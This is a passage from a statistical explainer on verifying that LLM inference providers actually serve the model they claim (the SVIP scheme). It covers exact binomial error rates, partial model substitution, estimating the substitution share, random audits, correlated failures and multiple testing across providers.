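| 0.7 | 10 or more | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3% |
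| 0.5 | 16 or more | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Hoeffding bound is the one in SVIP's theorem. The Chernoff bound comes from nearly the same argument but uses the actual pass rate. It is exp(−B × D(τ‖p1)), with

D(τ‖p) = τ ln(τ/p) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − p))

D measures how far a share of τ is from a pass rate of p. At τ = 0.5, D is 1.055 for the honest provider, which gives exp(−31.6), or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

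Both bounds are always at least as large as the exact error, so a user who relies on them never underestimates it. The normal formula can underestimate it. At τ = 0.85, the formula gives a wrongful rejection rate of about one in 10,600, while the true rate is one in 450. A platform that tested 10,000 honest providers with this rule would expect to reject one of them wrongly but would actually reject about 22.

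Exact sums still confirm Sun and colleagues' practical conclusion that both errors are below 1% for most thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. With 30 prompts, both errors are below 1% for every τ from 0.1 to 0.86, and with 10 prompts, for every τ above 0.1 and up to 0.8.

### Are 30 prompts enough?

Sun and colleagues justify the normal approximation by saying that 30 or more prompts are enough. Thirty is a common rule of thumb for averages, but for pass/fail results the number needed also depends on how rare the rarer result is. The usual textbook condition is at least five expected successes and five expected failures. In this example, the expected counts in 30 prompts are only 0.94 failures for an honest provider and 0.24 passes for a dishonest one.

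The normal approximation doesn't fit when so few failures are expected. An honest provider passes all 30 prompts 39% of the time. The approximation gives substantial probability to impossible results, with a 16% chance that the honest provider passes more than 30 prompts and a 31% chance that the dishonest provider passes fewer than zero.

The textbook condition would require 160 prompts for the honest provider and 618 for the dishonest one. Even then, the formula's estimates of small probabilities can be far too low. With 160 prompts and rejection at 11 or more failures, the formula gives a type-I error of 1.17%, close to the exact 1.24%. With rejection at 16 or more failures, it gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 17 times too small.

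Statisticians have criticized the use of such conditions for confidence intervals, a related problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) write in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that common textbook advice on when the normal interval is safe "cannot be trusted". Bowyer and colleagues advise against normal-based methods for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

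### Why the error grows in the tail

The number of passes is always a whole number, so every τ that requires 26 passes out of 30 has the same exact type-I error, 0.22%. The normal formula gives these thresholds different error rates, from 0.001% to 0.07%.

Second, the distribution is skewed. An honest provider can have at most one failure fewer than its average but many more, so bad results are more likely than under a symmetric bell curve. The standard measure of skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and −0.98 here. It shrinks with the square root of B, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

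He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, use an expansion that separates the two effects. When τB is a whole number, the expansion gives, for the honest provider,

exact − normal ≈ [−h/2 + m(x² − 1)/6] × φ(x)/√B

where x is the number of standard deviations between τ and p1, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at that distance. The step size, h, is 5.74 and the skewness of a single result, m, is 5.38 (ignoring its sign). The first term in the brackets comes from the steps and makes the normal value too high. The second comes from the skewness and makes it too low once x is greater than 1.

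The terms for the steps and the skewness cancel at about 2.05 standard deviations, which is why the formula does so well at τ = 0.9, 2.16 standard deviations from p1. By this expansion, each changes the result there by about two percentage points, in opposite directions. A user who checked the formula only at τ = 0.9 would overestimate its accuracy.

Further into the tail, the skewness dominates and the relative error becomes very large. The Berry–Esseen theorem, the best-known guarantee for the normal approximation, doesn't rule this out because it bounds only the absolute error.

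For pass/fail results with pass rate p, the theorem states that the exact and normal probabilities differ by at most

C × (p² + (1 − p)²)/√(Bp(1 − p))

Schulz proved in 2016 that C = 0.4097 is enough for every B, and no smaller constant works for all pass rates and batch sizes. In *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018), Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev used a supercomputer to get a slightly higher value, 0.409954.

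For the honest provider and 30 prompts, the limit is 40 percentage points. The largest actual difference is 23 points: the provider has at most one failure 76% of the time, but the normal approximation gives 53%. Guaranteeing a difference below one point would take about 49,000 prompts. Even then, the theorem would be little help with very small probabilities, because 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ differ by less than 10⁻¹⁶, which is well within the limit.

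Other theorems cover the relative error, as *Cramér-type Moderate Deviation Theorems for Nonnormal Approximation* (Shao, Zhang and Zhang, 2018) explains. *Sharp moderate and large deviations for sample quantiles* (2023) gives Cramér's classic result that the logarithm of the ratio between the exact and normal tails is of order (1 + x³)/√B. The normal value is therefore reliable in relative terms only while x³ is small compared with √B. This condition fails in SVIP's example, where x³ is about 3,200 and √B is 5.5.

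Adding prompts doesn't make the normal approximation more accurate if τ stays the same, because x grows with √B. At τ = 0.5, each extra prompt divides the exact type-I error by about 2.9 but the normal approximation by about 37. *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre* (Elezović, 2026) gives the correct rate, which is that binomial tails away from the mean shrink roughly like exp(−B × D). Here D is 1.055, and exp(1.055) is about 2.9. The normal formula in effect replaces D with x²/(2B), which is 3.62, and exp(3.62) is about 37.

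### What a continuity correction repairs

The standard correction for the steps puts the cutoff halfway between two whole numbers. If the user rejects at 26 or fewer passes, the corrected formula uses 26.5 where the original uses 27.

The corrected formula works well for symmetric distributions. If a substitute model passes half the time and the rule requires at least 21 passes out of 30, the exact type-II error is 2.14%. The original formula gives 1.42%, and the corrected one gives 2.23%.

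For the honest provider, the correction helps only near the average:

| Failures that lead to rejection | Exact type-I error | Normal | Normal with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 24% | 47% | 28% |
| 3 or more | 6.6% | 13% | 5.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.36% |
| 5 or more | 0.22% | 0.07% | 0.009% |
| 7 or more | 0.003% | 0.000006% | 0.0000003% |

From four failures on, the correction makes the result worse. It removes the error from the steps, which had been offsetting part of the error from the skewness. (The normal value for five failures is 0.07% here and 0.009% in the earlier table because τ = 0.85 corresponds to 25.5 passes, which is already the corrected cutoff.)

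A Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, suits this problem better. Zolotukhin and colleagues note that it is close to the binomial when the rarer result has a probability of at most about 3%. With an average of 0.94 failures, it gives a probability of 1.5% for four or more failures and 0.006% for seven or more. Both values are somewhat too high, which is safer than being too low.

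For a batch of 30, there is little reason to approximate. In a spreadsheet, BINOM.DIST(14, 30, 0.9687, TRUE) gives the exact type-I error at τ = 0.5. BINOM.DIST(15, 30, 0.9919, TRUE) gives the exact type-II error by counting the substitute's failures, which avoids subtracting from 1.

### When the formula is still useful

The normal approximation is accurate when both outcomes are common and the probability being estimated is not too small. *In praise (and search) of J. V. Uspensky* (2022) gives an example with 9,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The probability of more than 3,090 heads is 2.170%, and the normal approximation gives 2.209%.

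It is also convenient for planning, because it can be solved for the batch size. If both errors should be 1%, τ has to be 2.326 standard deviations below p1 and equally far above p0. Combining these two conditions gives

B = [2.326 × (√(p1(1 − p1)) + √(p0(1 − p0)))/(p1 − p0)]²

Suppose the substitute is a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-70B that passes 90% of the time. The formula gives 258 prompts. If the user rejects at 16 or more failures, exact sums give a type-I error of 0.8% and a type-II error of 1.2%. The user could start from 258 and add a few prompts until both exact errors are below 1%.

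For Llama-2-7B, the same formula gives 0.41 prompts, so one prompt should be more than enough to keep errors to 1%. But a single honest response fails 3.13% of the time.

### What if the pass rate is wrong?

The exact sums, the bounds and the normal formula all need a value for p1, and an error in that value can affect the result far more than the choice of formula does.

At τ = 0.9, the normal and exact type-I errors differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the honest failure rate, 2.80% to 3.49%, already moves the exact type-I error between 0.9% and 2.0%. A change in the kind of prompt has a much larger effect. The next table uses failure rates that Sun and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-70B, along with the 5% that their percentile rule aims for:

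| Honest responses that fail | Type-I error at τ = 0.9 | At τ = 0.7 | At τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13% (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | 1.4% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 5% (target) | 6.1% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 9.24% (ToxicChat) | 30% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 13.18% (web_questions) | 57% | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the user sends short factual questions and rejects a batch at four or more failures, an honest provider has a 57% chance of being rejected. The rough normal formula with the right per-question failure rate gives 70%, which is much closer than the 1.4% from the exact calculation with the wrong rate.

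At τ = 0.5, the type-I error rises by a factor of about two billion between the first row and the last. It grows as roughly the 16th power of the failure rate, because 16 responses have to fail. Even in the last row it is only two in ten million, so an honest provider is still very unlikely to fail the test.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general way to think about such tiny numbers. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability is

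P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a user's prompts resemble web_questions and a 90% chance that they resemble LMSYS-Chat-1M. At τ = 0.5, the type-I error is then about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Practically all of it comes from the web_questions case, so it makes no difference whether the LMSYS-Chat-1M term is 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁴⁹. At τ = 0.9, the same uncertainty raises the type-I error from 1.4% to 6.9%, which is enough to change which rule a platform should use.

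## What if only some prompts go to another model?

A provider can run Llama-3.1-70B on most prompts and send the rest to Llama-2-7B. This saves less money than substituting on every prompt, but it is much harder to detect. The substitution share, ρ, is the fraction of prompts that go to the substitute.

Suppose the provider picks these prompts at random. A response then comes from the specified model with probability 1 − ρ and from the substitute with probability ρ, so it passes with probability

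p(ρ) = (1 − ρ)p1 + ρp0 = p1 − ρ(p1 − p0)

With SVIP's measured rates (p1 = 96.87%, p0 = 0.81%), each percentage point of substitution lowers the pass rate by 0.96 points. At ρ = 10%, 87.3% of responses pass. The number of passes in a batch still follows a binomial distribution, with pass rate p(ρ), so the earlier exact sums still apply.

### How much substitution a batch test lets through

At τ = 0.5, a provider passes on average as long as p(ρ) is at least 50%, which holds for ρ up to (0.9687 − 0.5)/0.9606, or 48.8%. The provider can therefore replace the model on almost half of the prompts and still expect to pass. The type-II error of 6 × 10⁻²⁴ at this threshold applies only to a provider that replaces the model on every prompt.

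The table gives the exact probability that a partly dishonest provider passes a batch of 30 prompts:

| Substitution share, ρ | Average share of passes | 15 passes needed (τ = 0.5) | 21 passes needed (τ = 0.7) | 26 passes needed (τ = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.1% | over 99.9999% | 99.99% | 92% |
| 10% | 87.3% | over 99.9999% | 99.7% | 67% |
| 25% | 72.9% | 99.8% | 72% | 6% |
| 50% | 48.8% | 52% | 1.6% | 0.002% |

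If a provider substitutes another model on 10% of prompts, the test at τ = 0.5 catches it about once in 8.5 million batches. The strictest rule catches it one time in three. Tests based on text are also weak against partial substitution. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of resellers of model access, found that a closely related substitute escaped detection in 22% of simulations even when it answered half of the requests.

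### How many prompts are enough

To detect a small ρ, the user needs a τ just below p1 and a larger batch. The earlier normal formula for 1% errors gives the batch size if p(ρ) replaces p0. Since p1 − p(ρ) = ρ(p1 − p0), it becomes

B = [2.326 × (√(p1(1 − p1)) + √(p(ρ)(1 − p(ρ))))/(ρ(p1 − p0))]²

The last column below shows how many prompts would be enough if honest responses never failed.

| ρ | Prompts needed | τ | Prompts needed if p1 were 100% |
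|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36 | 90.1% | 17 |
| 10% | 151 | 93.6% | 45 |
| 5% | 463 | 95.0% | 91 |
| 1% | 8,125 | 96.4% | 462 |

The normal formula is adequate here, though it failed badly for very small error rates. For ρ = 10% and 151 prompts, if the user rejects the provider at 11 or more failures, the exact error rates are 0.83% for type I and 1.15% for type II. With 153 prompts and the same limit, both are just under 1%. The user has to fix the number of prompts in advance, since stopping early changes the error rates. For comparison, *API-TAIL*, which uses only text, detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings with 200 requests.

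The last column grows as 1/ρ. If honest responses never fail, a single failure proves substitution, so the user only has to send enough prompts to see one. The chance of seeing no failures in B prompts is (1 − ρ(1 − p0))ᴮ, which falls to 1% at about B = 4.6/ρ.

If honest responses sometimes fail, the user has to detect a small increase in failures despite random variation in the honest ones. When ρ is well below the false negative rate, that variation hardly depends on ρ, while the increase is proportional to ρ. The required batch size then grows as 1/ρ², because halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts.

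SVIP, with a false negative rate of 3.13%, falls between these two extremes. Halving the substitution rate from 10% to 5% triples the number of prompts needed, and halving it from 1% to 0.5% multiplies that number by 3.8.

No ordinary user will send 8,125 prompts to test one provider, although a platform could pool the results of 271 users who sent 30 each. Whether such a large test is needed depends on what the user is worried about. A provider that substitutes another model on 1% of prompts saves at most 1% of its computing costs, so it has little reason to cheat on that scale. But a user who relies on every answer may care about the one in a hundred that came from a weaker model.

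### A different distance threshold works better

Partial substitution also changes which distance threshold η is best. In the invented ROC example, η = 1.2 was the best choice for detecting a provider that always substitutes. For ρ = 10%, the formula gives a different answer:

| η | False negative rate | False positive rate | Prompts needed for ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.5% | 992 |
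| 1.2 | 10% | 2% | 333 |
| 1.4 | 5% | 8% | 226 |
| 1.6 | 2% | 20% | 170 |
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 40% | 153 |

The most lenient threshold is now the best, even though it lets 40% of the substitute's responses pass. Most prompts go to the specified model, so reducing its false alarms helps more than catching every substituted response. (Exact sums also give 153 prompts for η = 1.8.)

This strengthens the case for raising η for GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-40B, despite the smaller safety margin against compressed copies.

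### Can an algorithm find the substituted prompts?

Sun and colleagues consider a provider that occasionally switches models. They propose to infer which prompts it sent to another model using expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm for fitting a statistical model when some of the data is hidden. The hidden data here is which model handled each prompt.

The algorithm starts with guesses for p1, p0 and π, the share of prompts that go to the specified model. It then repeats two steps:

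1. For each response, calculate γ, the probability that it came from the specified model, given its result and the current guesses.
2. Update the guesses. The new π is the average γ. The new p1 is the share of passes when each response counts with weight γ, and the new p0 is the share of passes when each counts with weight 1 − γ.

By Bayes' rule, γ has only two possible values, one for every pass and one for every fail:

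γ(pass) = πp1/(πp1 + (1 − π)p0)

γ(fail) = π(1 − p1)/(π(1 − p1) + (1 − π)(1 − p0))

*SVIP* uses π for two opposite probabilities. The text defines it as the probability of switching to the smaller model, which is ρ, but the formulas use it as the probability of using the specified model, which is 1 − ρ. If the provider substitutes on 10% of prompts, the formulas need π = 0.9 and give a 22% chance that a response that fails the test came from the specified model. A user who follows the text and enters π = 0.1 would wrongly get 0.35%.

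More seriously, the algorithm can't learn p1, p0 and π from this data, because the results depend on them only through the overall pass rate, πp1 + (1 − π)p0. If 87 of 100 responses pass, any combination that gives 87% fits the results equally well, including one where the provider is honest and has a true pass rate of 87%.

Running the algorithm makes the problem visible. Write V̄ for the observed share of passes. After one round, the new value of πp1 is V̄ × γ(pass), because only passes contribute to it. The new overall pass rate is exactly V̄. Putting both into the formula for γ(pass) gives the value it already had, and the same happens for γ(fail). The algorithm therefore stops after one round, at a point that depends on the initial guesses. For 87 passes out of 100:

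| Initial guess: p1, p0, π | Fitted p1 | Fitted p0 | Fitted ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 10%, 99% | 92.7% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| 96.87%, 0.81%, 90% | 96.8% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 90%, 50%, 50% | 96.3% | 74.1% | 41.9% |

The second row looks sensible only because the guesses were already sensible. With one result per prompt, the process does not reliably infer the latent states, and more prompts would not help. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' statement that the process "enables reliable inference of the latent states".

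Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate the prevalence of a disease with an imperfect test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, show that using one such test on one population leaves three unknowns (the prevalence and the test's two error rates), but the data provide only one number, the share of positive tests. Adding tests can fix this. Three independent tests on each subject give seven independent counts for seven unknowns, and two tests on two populations with different prevalences give six counts for six unknowns.

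Repeated results would work for SVIP too. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 theorem by Blischke that separating a mixture of m binomial distributions takes at least 2m − 1 trials per group. For two models, the user would need three results known to come from the same model. The provider could run the extractor three times on one prompt's representations, using a different secret each time. But the results would have to be independent given the model, and results for one prompt may be correlated. Lewis and Torgerson warn of a similar problem with medical tests that rely on the same biology.

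### Estimating the substitution share

A simpler repair is to stop estimating p1 and p0 from the provider's responses. The platform has already measured both on its own hardware, which leaves ρ as the only unknown. Setting the expected pass rate equal to the observed share and solving gives

ρ̂ = (p1 − V̄)/(p1 − p0)

If the EM algorithm holds p1 and p0 fixed and updates only π, it converges to the same estimate (or to 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range).

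Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In their setting, ρ is the share of people who have a disease, and a failed response corresponds to a positive test. The test's sensitivity is then 1 − p0 and its specificity is p1.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to HIV tests in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The test's specificity was about 96.9%, so about 3% would test positive even if nobody had HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

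If p1 and p0 are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(V̄(1 − V̄)/B)/(p1 − p0)

Suppose 261 of 300 responses pass, so V̄ is 87%. The estimate is (0.9687 − 0.87)/0.9606, or 10.3%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval runs from 6.3% to 14.2%, which excludes zero.

In practice p1 and p0 are estimates as well. If the platform measured them on n1 and n0 responses, the standard error becomes

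SE = √(V̄(1 − V̄)/B + (1 − ρ̂)²p1(1 − p1)/n1 + ρ̂²p0(1 − p0)/n0)/(p1 − p0)

With 10,000 calibration responses from each model, this barely changes the result for 300 prompts, but a small calibration set can make the estimate too uncertain to be useful. In the HIV example, specificity was estimated from only 32 people, and the standard error of 3.7 points is larger than the estimate.

Calibration also limits how small a share the user can detect. The figure of 8,125 prompts for ρ = 1% applies only if p1 is known exactly. If the user estimates p1 from 10,000 honest responses, they need about 27,500 prompts, because the test must also allow for error in that estimate.

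The estimate can be negative. An honest provider passes all 30 prompts 39% of the time, which gives ρ̂ = −3.3%. Analysts usually report this as zero, but the confidence interval needs more care. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several methods on about a million simulated data sets. The traditional intervals contained the true value less often than they should. A Bayesian interval and a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel both worked well.

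### What can make the estimate wrong

Sampling error is often a smaller problem than using error rates measured on different prompts. Edwards and colleagues stress that a test's error rates have to carry over from the people it was validated on to the people in the study. SVIP's error rates did not carry over to web_questions, where 86.82% of honest Llama-3.1-70B responses passed. With the p1 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the formula then gives ρ̂ = 10.5%, so a user who sends short factual questions to an honest provider would conclude that about a tenth of them went to Llama-2-7B. Sending more prompts would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

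An error in p0 is less harmful because its direction is known. If V̄ is 87% and the substitute actually passes half the time, ρ is 21% instead of 10.3%. The estimate is lowest, at 10.2%, when p0 = 0. So if p1 is right, the user can say that, apart from sampling error, the provider used a substitute for at least about 10% of prompts, without knowing which substitute it ran.

Even knowing the correct ρ does not identify which prompts went to the substitute. At ρ = 10%, a failed response has a 78% chance of having come from the substitute. At ρ = 1%, the chance is only 24%, because most failures then come from the requested model. Lewis and Torgerson describe a similar case on an English cattle farm where about 1% of the animals had tuberculosis. The follow-up blood test was right for 96.5% of healthy animals, but an animal that tested positive had only a 20% chance of being infected.

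The formula also assumes that the choice of model doesn't depend on the prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, replace the fixed share with a function q(x), so that the provider can decide prompt by prompt and even take earlier requests into account. For example, the provider might send only programming questions to the smaller model. The user's estimate then applies only to the kinds of prompts in the batch.

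### Auditing a random sample of requests

SVIP's check takes less than 0.01 seconds, so a user can run it on every response. For slower checks, an auditor can test a random sample. The number of audits needed depends on ρ and on how often the check catches a substituted response, but not on how many requests the provider handles.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) build a system on this idea in *IMMACULATE*. For every response, the provider commits to the logits, the scores used to choose each token. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and, only after receiving an answer, asks for a proof of how far the committed logits deviate from logits recomputed at full precision. A request fails if too many of its tokens have large deviations. In the prototype, producing the proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, so auditing every request would be impractical.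 The commitments for ordinary requests slowed the provider by at most 1%.

Suppose the provider deviates on a share ρ of requests and the check catches a deviating request with probability d. Each audit then exposes the provider with probability ρd. If honest requests never fail, the chance of surviving N audits is (1 − ρd)ᴺ. To keep this at or below ε, the auditor needs

N = ln ε/ln(1 − ρd)

Guo and colleagues use ρ = 10%, d = 1% and ε = 5%, which gives about 3,000 audits. A d of 1% is realistic for subtle changes. When the provider used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the check caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of the requests, depending on the model and the kind of question. It caught 42% to 99% when the provider replaced a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model with the 8-billion-weight version. With d at 42%, 70 audits would be enough.

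Their actual rule allows for some failures by an honest provider. The auditor checks 3,000 requests a day and rejects the provider if four or more fail. Guo and colleagues put the false negative rate (the chance that an honest request fails) at no more than 1 in 100,000, so by the binomial formula an honest provider is rejected on at most about 3 days in 100 million. A provider with ρ = 10% and d = 1% averages three failures a day and has a 35% chance of being rejected each day. If the days are independent, its chance of passing 30 days in a row is about two in a million.

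The daily rule protects honest providers more strictly than it needs to. Rejecting at three failures would catch the dishonest provider on 58% of days and wrongly reject an honest one on about 4 days in a million.

All of this depends on honest requests failing only 1 time in 100,000, a rate Guo and colleagues could not measure directly. They tested thousands of honest requests, saw no failures, and extrapolated from the most extreme deviations with a statistical model of rare events. Without the extrapolation, the rule of three gives a much weaker bound: 3,000 honest requests with no failures show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1%, an honest provider would also average three failures a day, and the rejection rule would reject it as often as the dishonest one.

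Random auditing also fails if the provider can recognize audit requests. The provider could then run the specified model on those requests and the substitute on all the others, and the auditor would measure ρ = 0. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell audits from ordinary requests, which requires the auditor to imitate real users' accounts, timing and prompts. SVIP has an advantage here because users can run checks on their ordinary prompts.

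## What if errors are correlated or the test is repeated?

The batch calculations assume that each response passes or fails independently. In SVIP, one secret normally stays active for 400 to 600 prompts, so all 30 prompts in a batch usually share a secret. They often share a subject because one user wrote them, and they may also run on the same machine. If the extractor does badly with that secret, subject or machine, several responses from the requested model will fail for the same reason.

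SVIP found that error rates varied by subject, with honest Llama-3.1-70B responses failing about four times as often on short factual questions as on ordinary conversations. It gives no comparable figures for individual secrets, only averages over 30 secrets per prompt.

If failures are concentrated in a few secrets, the type-I error can be much higher than under independence, even when the average failure rate is low. Suppose that 2% of secrets make 60% of honest responses fail, and the rest make 2% fail. The average failure rate is 3.2%, close to the published figure. But a user with a bad secret would reject an honest provider 82% of the time at τ = 0.5, so the overall type-I error would be 1.6%, compared with 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ under independence. Sending a second batch under the same bad secret would not help much, because it would also fail 82% of the time.

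These numbers are invented, but a related test has shown a similar pattern. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, which identifies a model by how it answers requests for random digits. Across 218 pairs of a claimed model and a substitute, its type-I error averaged 1.7%, with a median of zero and a maximum of 55.7%.

### How much is a correlated batch worth?

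Let r be the correlation between two results in the same batch, q the failure rate and m the number of prompts. The variance of the number of failures has two parts:

- Each result contributes its own variance, q(1 − q), for a total of mq(1 − q).
- Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of results contributes a covariance of rq(1 − q).

The variance is mq(1 − q) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of this variance to the variance under independence. For r = 0.1 and 30 prompts, it is 3.9, so the batch is equivalent to 30/3.9, or about eight, independent prompts. Adding prompts under the same conditions doesn't help much, because the batch can never be equivalent to more than 1/r, or ten, independent prompts.

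Nobody has published r for SVIP. In education research, where students in the same seminar group tend to have similar results, most values of r lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. SVIP's failure rates on its three collections of prompts give a rough estimate of how much prompt subject contributes to r. If a third of batches came from each collection, the variance of the three failure rates divided by q(1 − q) would give r ≈ 0.02. Differences between secrets and machines would increase r further.

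### The type-I error with correlated failures

The design effect corrects the variance, but a type-I error depends on the tail of the distribution. The beta-binomial model describes the whole distribution. It assumes that each batch has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and that results are independent once that rate is fixed. Then

q = a/(a + b) and r = 1/(a + b + 1)

P(k failures) = C(m, k) × β(a + k, b + m − k)/β(a, b)

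where β is the beta function, available in most statistical software. For q = 3.13% and r = 0.1, a is 0.28 and b is 8.72. These are the type-I errors for 30 prompts:

| τ | Failures that lead to rejection | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 or more | 1.4% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.85 | 5 or more | 0.22% | 0.85% | 5.7% |
| 0.7 | 10 or more | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.78% |
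| 0.5 | 16 or more | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05% |

At τ = 0.5, the user would wrongly reject about one honest provider in 1,900, so the test is still good. Treating the batch as eight independent prompts would give a false rejection rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 300 times too low. The model also predicts that 65% of honest providers pass all 30 prompts, instead of 39%, because the same average number of failures is concentrated in fewer batches.

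The last two rows depend heavily on the shape of the Beta distribution, which nobody has checked for SVIP, so they are better read as a warning about tiny error rates than as measurements.

Correlation also matters when the provider is dishonest. A provider that replaces the model on 30% of requests may do so in long runs, such as during busy hours. In a simulation of IRIS with 80 requests, Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that detection fell from 100% with independent switching to 77% with runs averaging 16 requests. The nominal 95% interval for the substitution share contained the true share only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The type-I error barely changed, but only because the simulation treated honest responses as independent.

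### Measuring the correlation and reducing it

A single batch can't reveal r, because it gives only one share of failures. The platform can measure it by running many honest batches, each with its own secret and subject, and comparing how much the number of failures varies with what independence predicts. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* gives the formula:

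r = (design effect − 1)/(m − 1)

For batches of 30 prompts and a failure rate of 3.13%, the variance in the number of failures per batch is 0.91 if failures are independent. If the observed variance is 3.55, the design effect is 3.9 and the correlation r is 0.1. With 100 honest batches and no correlation, the estimate of r would usually be within about 0.012 of zero.

A user who has sent a provider many batches can do the same calculation, but the result is harder to interpret because a provider that runs Llama-3.1-70B on some days and Llama-2-7B on others would also produce a high r.

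The user can reduce the correlation by spreading the prompts over different conditions. If r = 0.1 comes entirely from the secret, ten secrets with three prompts each give a design effect of 1.2, so the 30 prompts give as much information as 25 independent ones. SVIP limits how often a user can get a new secret, so the platform may find it easier to combine a few results from each of many users with different secrets. Mixing subjects and testing on different days would reduce correlation from other sources.

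Another option is to set τ for the worst honest conditions, which doesn't require an estimate of r. *API-TAIL* does this for text-based tests, where a provider's settings can shift a whole batch at once. It simulates honest batches under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the threshold that gives a 5% type-I error for each, and uses the most lenient one. On 26 real services considered honest, the highest type-I error was 6.9%.

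This protection can make a test much weaker. Two rival text tests with the same calibration never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. SVIP can be somewhat lenient and still detect a provider that always runs Llama-2-7B, because that model passes so rarely.

### Testing many providers every day

A platform that tests each of 1,000 honest providers once a day with a type-I error of 1% will wrongly accuse about ten of them each day. If the tests are independent, 26% of the providers will be accused at least once within a month, and 97% within a year.

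The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation on a given day below 1%, the platform uses a type-I error of 0.001% for each of its 1,000 tests. This works because the chance of at least one of several events never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are related.

If failures within a batch are independent, a platform using SVIP can make this correction and still rarely accept a substitute. With 30 prompts, it would reject a provider at eight or more failures instead of five. A substitute that passes each prompt half the time would then be accepted 0.26% of the time, up from 0.003%. To keep the chance of any false accusation over a year below 1%, the platform would reject at ten or more failures.

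But the Bonferroni correction relies on each test's error rate being correct. With r = 0.1, 0.78% of honest batches have ten or more failures, so a rule of rejecting at ten, meant to prevent false accusations for a year, would produce about eight a day. Under the beta-binomial model, meeting even the daily limit would require a threshold of 23 failures.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer providers. It uses p-values. A provider's p-value is the probability that an honest provider would do at least as badly. Suppose a user compares five providers, wants at most a 5% chance of any false accusation, and gets these p-values:

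| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Holm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1% | 5%/5 = 1% | Reject |
| 1.1% | 1% | 5%/4 = 1.25% | Reject |
| 1.5% | 1% | 5%/3 = 1.67% | Reject |
| 20% | 1% | 5%/2 = 2.5% | Stop |
| 60% | 1% | – | – |

In Holm's method, the user starts with the smallest p-value, moves up, and stops at the first one above its limit. This rejects three providers, while Bonferroni rejects one. With 1,000 providers, the two methods differ little unless many providers are dishonest, because Holm's second limit is 1/999 of the total allowed error rate instead of 1/1,000.

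Repeated testing can also happen before anyone contacts a provider. In one version of IRIS, the auditor tries four thresholds on calibration data and keeps the one that appears to need the fewest queries. With 30% substitution, this raised the type-I error for the worst pair of models to 47.5%. Dividing the calibration error among the four thresholds reduced it to 16.8% but required more queries.

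### What does a failed batch mean if cheating is rare?

After a failed batch, the user wants to know the chance that the provider is dishonest. This depends on how common cheating is as well as on the type-I error. If c is the share of dishonest providers, w the chance that a dishonest provider fails the batch, and α the type-I error, Bayes' rule gives

P(dishonest | failed batch) = cw/(cw + (1 − c)α)

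This table assumes that dishonest providers always fail (w = 1):

| Share of dishonest providers | Type-I error 1% | Type-I error 0.05% |
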